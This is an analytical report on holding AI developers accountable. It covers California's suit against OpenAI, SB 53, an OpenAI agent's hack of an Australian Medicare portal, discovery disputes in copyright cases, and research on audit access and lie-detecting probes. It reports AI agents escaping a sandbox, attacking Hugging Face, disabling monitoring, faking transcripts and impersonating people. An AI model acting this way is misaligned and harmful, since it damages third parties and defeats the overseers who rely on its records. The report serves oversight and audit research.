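In his reply to the Associated Press, Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He listed what the company had done since the attack, including publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening safeguards and creating the reporting framework. Even if all of this is true, it does not settle whether the assurances before the attack were accurate. The answer is only mildly evasive, since few companies would rebut a complaint point by point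 in a press comment on the day of filing, and OpenAI will have to answer more precisely in court.

Bonta sued partly under California's Unfair Competition Law. The law suits a case about selective truth because it covers statements that are true but likely to mislead, as the state's supreme court said in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). *Vinyas's Shortform* (2026) lists the other claims, which include unfairly building highly capable models without safeguards to match the risk, and creating a public nuisance. Bonta also treats the agents' deceptive acts, such as using stolen credentials and impersonating others, as OpenAI's own.

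Some of the state's evidence comes from reports that OpenAI chose to publish. Bonta cites the company's disclosure about disabled monitoring and a later research paper in which it found that more capable models are harder to supervise. A company that expects its candid research to appear in a lawsuit may do less of it, as Dahm and colleagues' model of disclosure rules suggests. OpenAI could also reduce its legal risk by promising less.

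Vinyas argues that if OpenAI did stonewall the state, it is hard to believe that the company published its statements about transparency in good faith. But the lawyers who answer a subpoena are usually not the researchers who write a disclosure framework, so the researchers could have been sincere even if the lawyers stonewalled.

### Why SB 53 did not require a report

California already had a law for companies like OpenAI. SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

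- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not apply to tests designed to provoke such behaviour.

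The law did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The attack physically hurt nobody, and nobody has reported damage anywhere near $1 billion. Losing control of hundreds of agents is reportable under the law's third category only if somebody is injured or dies. Perhaps none of the 80 incidents was reportable.

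The fourth category is the closest match. KQED published its story the week OpenAI disclosed the attack, before METR discovered that some agents had faked parts of their own transcripts. The hacking test was meant to measure hacking, so it would be a stretch to say it was designed to provoke deception of OpenAI. But all the fakes METR found were small experiments, and a company could honestly conclude that they did not materially raise the risk of a disaster. The agents that disabled monitoring inside OpenAI are a better candidate, though a lawyer could still dispute whether they raised that risk "materially".

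OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, on 21 July. It had little chance of keeping the attack secret, because Hugging Face had discovered the intrusion and had its own records. The weakness in SB 53 matters more for incidents that nobody outside the company can see.

SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or about how they manage those risks. It bars large developers from misleading the public about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. The law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, so it might excuse an honest mistake about the strength of a test environment.

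On the first page of his complaint, Bonta cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's nuisance law instead. The older laws may be easier to use here because he doesn't have to tie each misleading statement to a possible catastrophe. A legislature that wanted to cover another incident like the Hugging Face one could remove the requirement of injury from the third category and define loss of control precisely. It would also need to set a reporting threshold, or developers would send the state too many reports of minor incidents, such as an agent briefly opening the wrong file.

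### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, somebody asked an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then hacked into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

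*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, released them on 23 November at the request of Senator Fatima Payman.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal. | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident. | 54 |
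| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | The agency's cybersecurity staff find the email. | 84 |
| 14 September | They begin checking whether the weakness is real. | 87 |
| 15 September | They confirm it. | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials learn of the breach. | 92 |

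OpenAI accounts for the first 83 of these days and the Australian government for the last nine. Part of OpenAI's delay is excusable, because it found the breach in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". If software flagged only one run in a million as suspicious, staff would have a thousand to examine for every billion runs. That helps explain the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the incident, but not the 29 days between that record and the email. The company would have needed some of those 29 days to work out what the agent had touched.

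Delay can also destroy evidence, because many organisations delete server logs within a few months. Those logs are the best independent record of what an intruder did. OpenAI could have sent Services Australia a two-line warning in August asking it to preserve its logs, and provided details later.

In the email, OpenAI wrote that its model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The company also offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But it called the matter a "security vulnerability", wrote that the model had "identified a way to make the server carry out instructions", and sent the email to an address where members of the public report weaknesses. Somebody sorting through tip-offs could easily read the email as advice about a flaw and miss that the model had already exploited it.

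OpenAI's most important claim was that its review had found "no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials". That finding is only as reliable as the review was thorough, and readers can't judge how thorough it was without knowing which records OpenAI examined. OpenAI could see what its agent had typed and received, and Services Australia could see what its server had sent, if it still had the logs. If the two sets of records agreed, the claim would be much stronger than if it rested on either party's word alone.

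The passages of the email in Information Age also do not mention the agent's earlier attempt on the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. That attempt failed, and the email went to a different agency, so there may have been an ordinary reason to leave it out. An investigator would still want to ask, "Which other Australian systems did this agent, or any other, try to enter?" Because the question covers failed attempts as well as successful ones, OpenAI could not answer it truthfully by describing only one portal.

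The government's own delay was partly due to routing. Staff checked the inbox once a day, and the email sat there for almost 36 hours. A weekend then passed before they began validating the report. It was reasonable to check the claim before alarming the prime minister's office, but the country's AI Safety Institute, which could have helped with the checking, also heard nothing for nine days. Oversight bodies could avoid most of this delay by giving developers a monitored address for reporting AI incidents, with somebody on duty at weekends.

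The messages also show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready to. So the public depended on two organisations that each had some interest in controlling when the news came out. Gallagher's release let outsiders check both, because neither could change the emails' timestamps afterwards.

In his complaint, Bonta mentions attacks on "foreign government databases storing sensitive health information". If he means the Medicare portal, his wording makes the incident sound worse than what has become public so far, since the portal reports statistics and OpenAI denies that its agent reached patients' records. A complaint is one side's argument, so it needs to be checked for omissions too.

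### What the FTC is asking for

The FTC confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, in an inquiry it had begun that summer. It wants documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Axios reported that later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. The FTC has not announced any findings.

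The agency is relying on its general power to stop unfair or deceptive practices, and it has long treated misleading omissions as deception. When it demands documents in consumer protection cases, the recipient must normally swear that it has produced everything the demand covers. Any omission then makes the sworn statement false, as with a signed list of incidents.

Testimony is a useful addition to documents because an executive has to respond to follow-up questions. An FTC lawyer who already has an incident report can withhold it until the executive has answered, as trained police interviewers do. The executive may genuinely not have heard of the incident, which would matter if the company has told the public that its leadership reviews every serious incident.

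The FTC can also demand documents from companies it does not suspect of anything, including cloud providers, outside evaluators and victims such as Hugging Face. State governments are gathering evidence as well. Vinyas mentions suits against OpenAI by Florida, Texas and a group of eight other states. With California, that makes 11 states. The FTC may share material with state law enforcement officials who agree to keep it confidential, so it could compare OpenAI's answers to different governments, much as California's regulators could compare the videos they received from Cruise.

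Several sources can even help to estimate how many incidents nobody has mentioned. Suppose a developer gives the FTC a list of $n_1$ incidents, while victims and cloud companies independently report $n_2$, and $m$ incidents appear on both lists. The share of outside reports that the developer's list includes is $m/n_2$. If the list is equally complete for all incidents, the total number is roughly

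$$N \approx \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}.$$

Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. With 45 incidents on the developer's list, 20 reported by outsiders and 15 in both groups, the estimated total is 60. Five of the incidents that outsiders reported are missing from the developer's list, and the calculation suggests that about ten more are missing from both.

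The estimate will usually be too low, because the two lists aren't independent. A victim that notices an intrusion tends to complain to the developer, which then adds the incident to its own list. OpenAI says it learned about the Hugging Face attack this way. No outside victim can report an incident that affected only the developer's own computers, so outside reports can't be used to estimate how many of those the developer left out.

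Some of the most worrying incidents in California's complaint are of that kind, including the one in which agents took over parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI holds nearly all the records of these incidents. Bonta says the company has not turned them over in response to his subpoena, but now that he has sued, he can ask a judge to order it to do so.

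## Court-ordered inspection of training records

Newspapers and book authors have tried for about three years to get records from OpenAI through the courts, and California's attorney general is now starting to do the same. Their copyright lawsuits allege that OpenAI copied their work to train its models, and that ChatGPT sometimes repeats it to users. OpenAI answers that training is fair use, an exception in American copyright law. A federal court in New York has combined 16 of these lawsuits, according to the National Law Review (2026). Magistrate Judge Ona Wang runs discovery, the stage before trial in which each side can demand evidence from the other. District Judge Sidney Stein reviews her orders when a party objects.

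### A supervised room in San Francisco

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 and eight weeks later asked for documents showing which of its articles were in the training data. OpenAI offered to let the plaintiffs inspect the data themselves. At a hearing in September 2024, OpenAI said that it had no tools to search the data efficiently and that a search would take either side a very long time. Wang then ordered what the parties call the sandbox, a room in San Francisco where the plaintiffs' experts could search the data on laptops that OpenAI supplied.

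OpenAI still controlled the machines. In a motion for sanctions filed in July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week alone. They also say that OpenAI shut down searches in progress and refused to install some of their software.

In November 2024 OpenAI's engineers erased programs and search results that the newspapers had stored on one machine. The newspapers' teams had by then spent more than 150 hours searching, and the files OpenAI recovered were too incomplete for them to trace their articles, according to The Verge Today (2024). The Times's lawyers wrote that they had "no reason to believe" the erasure was intentional. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* blames a setup change that the Times had requested. It says the change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive where the Times should not have been keeping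 its searches, and that the newspapers only had to rerun them.

Whoever was at fault, the newspapers had kept the only copy of their search results on a computer belonging to the company they were investigating. The expert in the Tesla crash case, by contrast, worked from a copy of the car's data. An oversight body that has to inspect records on a developer's premises could at least insist on sending its search results to a neutral custodian every evening.

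The two sides spent three more months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run. According to the News Plaintiffs, in June 2025 OpenAI handed over the results of searches for the newspapers' articles that it had already run for its own purposes. That was nine months after it told Wang it lacked efficient tools.

### Twenty million conversations

The newspapers needed users' conversations to find out how often ChatGPT repeated their articles. OpenAI says the newspapers first demanded 1.4 billion. They later asked for 120 million and accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million as a first step. OpenAI then offered to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations involving the plaintiffs' work.

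OpenAI's main objection was privacy. In a letter to Wang that Willison (2025) quotes, the company wrote that courts don't let people who sue Google dig through millions of users' private emails. The newspapers called this "simply a pretext". Wang ordered the whole sample, and Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026) lists the protections Wang considered sufficient: the reduction from tens of billions of conversations to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting how the parties may use the material.

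Wang also reasoned that conversations without any of the plaintiffs' work could bear on the fair use defence. Measuring how rare copying is also requires counting these conversations. If OpenAI had made the selection, the newspapers would have been unable to tell what the company's search had missed, as METR's investigators were with their first 80 transcripts.

OpenAI produced the sample in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation. It had used an AI tool with extra layers of redaction. Wang called the result "unusable", and OpenAI delivered a more readable version on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering facts.

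The sample had also changed. According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI replaced more than a million of the chosen conversations because it had deleted them, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They put the replacements at 10% of the sample, but the two figures add up to about 1.7 million, or 9%.

The effect of such a gap depends on why the conversations disappeared. Let $m$ be the missing share of the original sample and $p$ the share of surviving conversations that repeat an article. The share in the original sample could then be anywhere between

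$$(1-m)p \quad \text{and} \quad (1-m)p + m.$$

If $p$ were 1% and $m$ were 9%, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.9% to 9.9%. It would be close to 1% if the chats were lost at random. But users choose which chats to delete, and people who had used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be more likely to delete those chats. The newspapers also allege that the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched articles from the web.

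Wang had tried to prevent this by ordering OpenAI on 13 May 2025 to preserve all the conversation logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI objected that the order covered chats erased by users who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Stein kept the order in force in June, according to Law360. OpenAI says it later won back users' control over their chats. In February 2026 Wang said there was still an issue about "how and whether" OpenAI had complied.

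A narrower order might have protected more users. In January 2025 the newspapers asked the court to make OpenAI preserve conversations containing their work, but OpenAI replied that it had no existing way to identify those conversations. Once the court accepted this, it could only order OpenAI to preserve all conversations or none.

### What OpenAI could already search

In May 2025 Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee, swore that the company would have to design a custom system to search its conversation logs for particular content. But OpenAI had been running an internal programme, Project Giraffe, which studied how its models repeated copyrighted text and built a filter to block it. By June 2023 the programme had collected 78 million ChatGPT conversations with personal details removed. The newspapers say OpenAI could search these conversations, and they accuse it of hiding that ability for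 two years.

OpenAI had named Monaco to testify for the whole company. After his first deposition, in January 2026, Wang found that he had been poorly prepared and that objections had frustrated the questioning. She ordered him to testify for another three and a half hours, according to a press report that Currier reposted. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March she also ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million more conversations and parts of its president's journal.

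Some of OpenAI's answers may have been true in a narrow sense. Searching 78 million prepared conversations is a much smaller job than searching an archive of tens of billions, most of them compressed. When the newspapers said they believed one dataset contained an analysis of copying in users' conversations, OpenAI's lawyer replied that the belief "was mistaken". That could be accurate if the dataset held the conversations and the analysis was elsewhere. A better question would have been, "What searches of any user conversations have you run, for any purpose, and where are the results?"

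OpenAI spent months opposing production of the 78 million conversations, then told the newspapers in May 2026 that the conversations had been on the inspection machine since April 2025. It may have hidden them there or lost track of its own files.

The newspapers want Wang to bar OpenAI from using the 20 million conversations as evidence, to treat it as established that ChatGPT copied their work substantially and systematically, and to make OpenAI pay their costs. OpenAI responded in August that the newspapers were trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). The sanctions motion was apparently still undecided in early December.

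Under the federal rules, a judge may tell a jury to presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable to the party that lost it only if that party intended to keep it from its opponent. The newspapers must show that such intent is more likely than not. Grossman's buyer needs no proof of intent to assume that an unlabelled box is empty, but courts are more cautious because honest companies also lose records.

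### Why two book datasets disappeared

The authors' dispute with OpenAI concerns data that no longer existed when they sued. In 2018 an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from the website Library Genesis (LibGen). OpenAI made two datasets from the books, Books1 and Books2, trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on them, and deleted both in mid-2022. The authors asked why OpenAI had deleted the datasets, and *Opinion & Order* (Stein, 2026) recounts OpenAI's replies.

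| Date | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | It deleted the datasets "due to their non-use". |
| January 2025 | Lawyers took part in the decision, and its witness may not say more. |
| May 2025 | The reasons are privileged (confidential because they involve legal advice), but the authors may ask about non-use. |
| June 2025 | It withdraws its earlier mentions of non-use. |
| July 2025 | It does not believe there are any reasons that are not privileged. |

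OpenAI's lawyers later told Wang that the letters mentioning non-use were never "intended to describe all the reasons for the removal". So the first answer may have been true but incomplete. According to *In Re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), the writers suing OpenAI allege that its staff called the datasets LibGen1 and LibGen2, and that these are the only training datasets the company has ever deleted. If OpenAI kept other datasets it had stopped using, non-use can't fully explain why it deleted these two.

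In October 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over workplace Slack messages about the deletion. OpenAI had withheld all of one long exchange because it included lawyers, but Wang found that most of the messages in it contained no request for legal advice, according to the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025). In November she ruled that OpenAI had lost its privilege over lawyers' messages about the deletion, partly because the company kept changing its position.

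Stein reversed the second ruling in February 2026. He reasoned that "non-use" revealed no legal advice, so OpenAI had not given up any privilege by mentioning it. At an earlier hearing, he had said that the company's wavering was "not a good look". The authors did not get the lawyers' messages, but they did get the Slack messages, the names of people involved in the decision, and recovered versions of both datasets, which they consider incomplete.

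To keep those messages private, OpenAI promised not to argue that it believed its conduct was legal. Giving up that argument could be expensive, because a court can award up to $150,000 for each work that a company infringed wilfully. A regulator could similarly allow a developer to claim good faith only if it opens the internal records that would test the claim. Developers could face the same choice between privacy and a good-faith defence under SB 53's exemption for good-faith statements.

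### Anthropic's pirated library

Anthropic got into legal trouble for keeping copies of books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a group of authors sued the company in California in August 2024. Anthropic had already acknowledged using the Pile, a public collection of text that included about 197,000 pirated books known as Books3, and the authors centered their first complaint on it.

Discovery showed that Books3 was a small part of what Anthropic had downloaded. Judge William Alsup's June 2025 order describes at least five million copies downloaded from LibGen in 2021 and at least two million from another pirate library in 2022. Books3, the part known to the public, therefore made up less than 3% of the total, though the total includes duplicates. Anthropic later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. Anthropic had truthfully acknowledged using the Pile, but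 outsiders could not have inferred these other sources from that acknowledgement.

Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, the biggest copyright settlement as of July 2026, according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). It covers roughly 480,000 books at about $3,000 each. Alsup had ruled that the training itself was fair use, though news stories often describe the settlement as payment for training on pirated books. Anthropic still faced liability for acquiring pirated copies and keeping them in a permanent library. By settling, it also avoided a trial at which the authors could have presented more of its records in public.

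ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025) argued that developers can be faulted whether they keep pirated books or delete them. Alsup faulted Anthropic for keeping them, while Wang thought that deleting them might be evidence of OpenAI's guilt. A developer can partly avoid this problem by deleting the books but keeping a list of their titles, sources and dates, and a record of who decided to delete them and why.

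### What a published summary can reveal

California has tried to get some of this information without a lawsuit. Since 1 January 2026, its law AB 2013 has required developers of publicly available generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must give the sources and collection dates of the data and state whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026).

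The middle column of the table contains invented statements that a developer could make truthfully.

| Question | Possible summary | What litigation brought out |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the books come from? | "Collections of digital books available online, and printed books" | Anthropic downloaded over seven million copies from pirate libraries. |
| Are any under copyright? | "Yes" | Roughly 480,000 works qualified for the settlement. |
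| Does the developer still have the data? | Nothing | OpenAI deleted two datasets and later recovered versions of them. |

A regulator could object that the first answer is too vague to count as naming a source, but only if it had some reason to suspect that the vagueness mattered.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block California's AB 2013 three days before it took effect. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* reports that xAI called the law a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that would give competitors a roadmap. xAI also argued that the law violated its right to free speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case, criticising xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The law firm Jones Walker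 stresses that the judge did not decide whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed, and briefs are due into late July, according to the policy group CAIDP.

xAI's vagueness hurt its case because xAI had the burden of proof. A company claiming that disclosure would destroy a secret has to describe that secret, and it can give a judge the details in private. AB 2013 has no private way to submit information, so the state can't ask for much more detail without also revealing it to xAI's rivals.

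Summaries are cheaper than lawsuits, anyone can read them, and they cover developers nobody has sued. They also commit a company to a statement that later evidence can contradict. If Anthropic had published a summary in 2023 that mentioned only Books3, the download records would have proved it incomplete.

### What courts add, and what it costs

Regulators can often demand documents, but few have plaintiffs like the newspapers working alongside them. The News Plaintiffs count at least 14 motions and 11 hearings over the disputed records. They could risk annoying OpenAI because, unlike METR, they didn't depend on its goodwill for access. They could also question a witness under oath, compare the answers with five earlier sworn declarations, and ask a judge to punish any contradiction.

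Paid opponents also leave out information. In October 2026 Stein barred the authors from relying on a study of how AI-written books affect the market (PayAuthors, *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report*, 2026). OpenAI had complained that the plaintiffs' lawyers did not disclose that they had funded the study. OpenAI also accuses the Times of deleting evidence of the newspaper's own use of OpenAI's models. A court can hear both accusations, but when a regulator questions a developer, usually nobody checks the regulator's own evidence.

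The newspapers asked for conversation logs in May 2024 and waited 20 months for a readable sample. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that in early November 2026 they were still waiting for a ruling on whether the case needed a trial. A safety regulator facing the same delay would be studying models that OpenAI had already replaced.

The public also sees little of what the parties find. The New York Times (2026), reporting on its own case, noted that Monaco's second deposition, the main evidence that OpenAI misled the court, is largely blacked out in the public filings. Some records do come out eventually. In messages unsealed in September 2026, the head of ChatGPT called AI products "largely substitutive" for publishers' work (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case*). OpenAI says on its website that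 its training and use of AI "do not substitute for, or harm, the markets for the original works". The message doesn't settle the legal question, but readers of the website could not have known about it before it was unsealed.

The newspapers may search the training data only for their own articles, because their claims are about those articles. If their experts noticed instructions for making a pathogen in the data, the court's confidentiality order might prevent them from telling a safety regulator. A regulator could ask the judge for access, but it would do better with its own inspection powers. It would also need technical help, because a lawyer can't tell by reading a dataset whether it is the one a model was trained on.

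## What auditors can learn from model weights and training records

A technical auditor can sometimes tell whether a company trained its model on a particular dataset, because training leaves traces in the model. For example, a language model predicts a passage unusually well just after training on it. Looking for such traces requires more than asking the model questions. Researchers have measured how much some kinds of additional access help, and have found partial ways to check that a developer's records are genuine.

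### From outputs to training records

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and choosing among the likely ones. It calculates these probabilities by passing lists of numbers, called activations, through dozens of layers. The model's weights determine how each layer turns one list into the next. An auditor with black-box access sees only the model's outputs, while white-box access also includes the weights and activations.

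The claims in the table are invented examples of what a developer might say.

| Access | Developer's claim | How an auditor could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | "The model refuses to write malicious software." | Ask for it in many different ways. |
| Output probabilities | "It almost never gives this dangerous answer." | Read off the answer's probability instead of waiting for it to appear. |
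| Internal activity | "Its advice doesn't depend on the user's politics." | Check whether the activity reveals the user's politics at all. |
| Weights | "You tested the same model that customers use." | Run the weights independently and compare the answers with those customers get. |
| Ability to retrain | "We removed its knowledge of how to make pathogens." | Train it on a few related examples and see whether the knowledge returns. |
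| Training records | "We never trained it on hacking manuals." | Search the data, then check that the records are genuine. |

Auditors who can see a model's output probabilities need to ask it far fewer questions. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an auditor who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. An auditor who knew which wording to look for could find it immediately by checking the probabilities.

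A developer doesn't have to grant these kinds of access in a fixed order. OpenAI has let customers retrain GPT-3.5 without seeing its weights, and a company could give auditors its training data without giving them access to the model.

### The argument against black-box audits

At the start of 2024, the known outside audits of leading proprietary models relied mainly on black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argued that auditors need more. Testing can reveal failures but can't rule them out, because a model accepts too many possible inputs to test them all. The auditor also can't separate the model from the filters around it, so a dangerous model behind a good filter looks safe. A developer that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

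White-box access lets auditors search for failures much more systematically. Software can use the weights to calculate how each small change to an input would affect the output, and then build inputs that make the model fail. Casper and colleagues note that attackers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running such searches on models with published weights and then trying the results on the closed models. This is good evidence for white-box methods, but it also means that auditors with only black-box access can get some of the same benefits.

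In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) defended black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit because it gives direct evidence about the system, works regardless of the system's internal design, and carries less risk of leaks. They also wrote that its results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. That is true only if the developer treats the auditor like any other customer, and a developer that hosts the model can treat the auditor differently.

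In 2025 Samuel Marks and others tested whether auditors could uncover an objective hidden in a language model's training. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that a team with the weights and training data found it, while a team that could only send the model questions did not. This supports Casper and colleagues, but the successful team had both the weights and the data, and the teams may also have differed in skill. The training data may well have mattered more than the weights, because training a model towards an objective usually requires putting examples of it in the data. Goyal and colleagues also cite a comparison of lie detectors in which white-box methods beat black-box ones only slightly.

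### Exchanging access for questions and computing power

Developers resist giving access because it could expose trade secrets. Goyal and colleagues therefore asked whether an auditor with less access could compensate with more data or computing power. Their auditor was a probe, a small neural network trained to audit using examples with known answers. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could see, how many queries it could make, and how many parameters (adjustable numbers) the probe had. They ran every combination 64 times with different random choices.

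| Task | Models audited | Queries | Probe parameters | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 | More queries and a larger probe |
| Detect a response that belongs to a different query | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 | More access |
| Detect a language model's lies | 4 language models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 | Access to one internal layer |

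A classifier sorts cases into categories, such as loan applicants to accept or refuse. In the first task, the probe estimated the gap between the classifier's average decisions for two groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, going from 4 queries to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. More access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of outputs, which a black-box auditor can already see. A regulator that suspects discrimination may therefore do better to insist on more queries than on access to the weights.

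### Catching a swapped answer

In the second task, the developer cheats. For example, an auditor might ask whether a bank's model would approve a particular applicant for a loan. The model would reject that applicant, so the developer runs the model on a similar applicant whom it approves and reports that result instead.

To make the swap hard to spot, the researchers searched a pool of 2,000 inputs for those that produced the opposite decision with about the same confidence, and chose the one closest to the real query. They trained the probe on honest and swapped responses from about 1,050 models, then tested it on one response at a time from about 240 models not used in training.

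As with the earnings calls, the score is how often the probe ranks a swapped response as more suspicious than an honest one, so guessing scores 0.50. Goyal and colleagues give the average gain from each step of access, and the last column adds these gains up.

| What the developer reports | Average gain | Approximate score |
|---|---|---|
| Decision only | None | 0.50 |
| Also the raw score behind the decision | 0.08 | 0.58 |
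| Also the internal layer closest to the output | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| Also the middle layer | Almost none | 0.64 |
| Also the layer closest to the input | 0.05 | 0.69 |

With the decision alone, no amount of data or computing power helped, because "accept" doesn't show which applicant it belongs to. The layer closest to the input probably helped because it keeps details about the applicant that later layers discard. About 100 query points per model were enough, and a larger probe rarely made a difference.

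Even when the probes use every layer, their average score of 0.69 is barely better than that of the word counts used to detect deceptive earnings calls. That average includes probes trained on a single query point per model, which could perform little better than chance, so a well-equipped auditor would score higher. An auditor could also combine weak suspicions about many responses.

Auditors can catch a swap far more easily when the developer chooses the substitute input carelessly. The researchers also tried choosing the most similar input with the opposite decision, without matching the confidence. These inputs tended to be borderline cases with raw scores near zero, so the raw score alone was enough to detect the swaps almost perfectly.

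An auditor with a copy of the weights wouldn't need a probe for this task, because they could run the query again and see the true answer. The probe is useful if the developer agrees, as a compromise, to share the model's internal activity but not its weights.

### When the internal data is false too

The swapped responses in this experiment already came with misleading internal data, which was genuine activity from the wrong query. Goyal and colleagues argue that faking many layers is harder than changing one answer, though an auditor needs a sophisticated probe and many samples to detect the fake.

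A developer could evade a probe trained to detect mismatches between query and activity by running the auditor's real query through a different, better-behaved model and reporting that model's answer and activity. The query and activity would then match, leaving the probe little to detect. The experiment did not test this. To prevent it, the auditor has to know which weights produced the activity, either by holding a copy or by making the developer commit to one set of weights in advance.

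The exact scores are unlikely to carry over to large models. Each classifier took five numbers as input and had 865 parameters, while one of the language models in the third task had about 80 million times as many. A swap may also be easier to notice in a language model, because a reply usually refers to the question. But if an answer could plausibly belong to either query, probably nobody can detect the swap from that answer alone, even in a large model.

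### Lies by the model itself

The third task concerned lies by an AI model rather than by its developer. Investigators have reason to worry about these lies too, because METR used AI assistants to read OpenAI's transcripts and could not rule out that the assistants had lied.

Four language models were told either to be truthful or to deceive when classifying simple statements as true or false. A reply counted as a lie only if the model was told to deceive and misclassified a statement that it classified correctly when told to be truthful. The probe's input included the question and reply but not the instructions. The table gives the largest probe's average scores, with 0.50 again equivalent to guessing.

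| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Also the word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Also one internal layer, near the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Also five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Using one internal layer with 100 transcripts gave slightly better results than using 3,000 transcripts alone. Deeper layers added little, unlike with the classifiers. Results from the text alone ranged from 0.80 for Mistral to 0.93 for Gemma, so an access rule that suits one model may be too strict or too lax for another.

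The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on, including denying knowledge of hazardous facts, choosing a wrong answer for a user with harmful intent, and misdescribing the model's own character. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For wrong answers to users with harmful intent, the probes did no better than guessing on two of the three models tested. On average, more training data made the probes with access to internal layers worse at catching new kinds of lie. They may partly have learned to recognise when a model is following an instruction to lie, which wouldn't help detect a model that lies without being told to.

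The results of the three tasks support Casper and colleagues' view for audits of deception, but not for every kind of audit. They also show that white-box access can make an auditor wrongly confident.

### A fingerprint lodged before the inquiry

Even an auditor with full access to training records can't be sure that the developer didn't rewrite them first. If the developer lodges a cryptographic hash of the records (the short code suggested earlier for incident logs) before an inquiry begins, the auditor can use it to check whether the records have changed since.

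Suppose a developer's record lists its training data in thousands of documents: 130 of web pages, 45 of hacking manuals and 300 of chat logs. To calculate a toy fingerprint of these numbers by hand, an auditor multiplies 130 by 31, adds 45 and keeps the last three digits. The auditor then multiplies the result by 31, adds 300 and again keeps the last three digits.

| Record | After two sources | Fingerprint |
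|---|---|---|
| True record: 130, 45, 300 | 4,075, so 075 | 2,625, so 625 |
| Manuals removed: 130, 0, 300 | 4,030, so 030 | 1,230, so 230 |
| Manuals removed, chat logs inflated: 130, 0, 695 | 4,030, so 030 | 1,625, so 625 |

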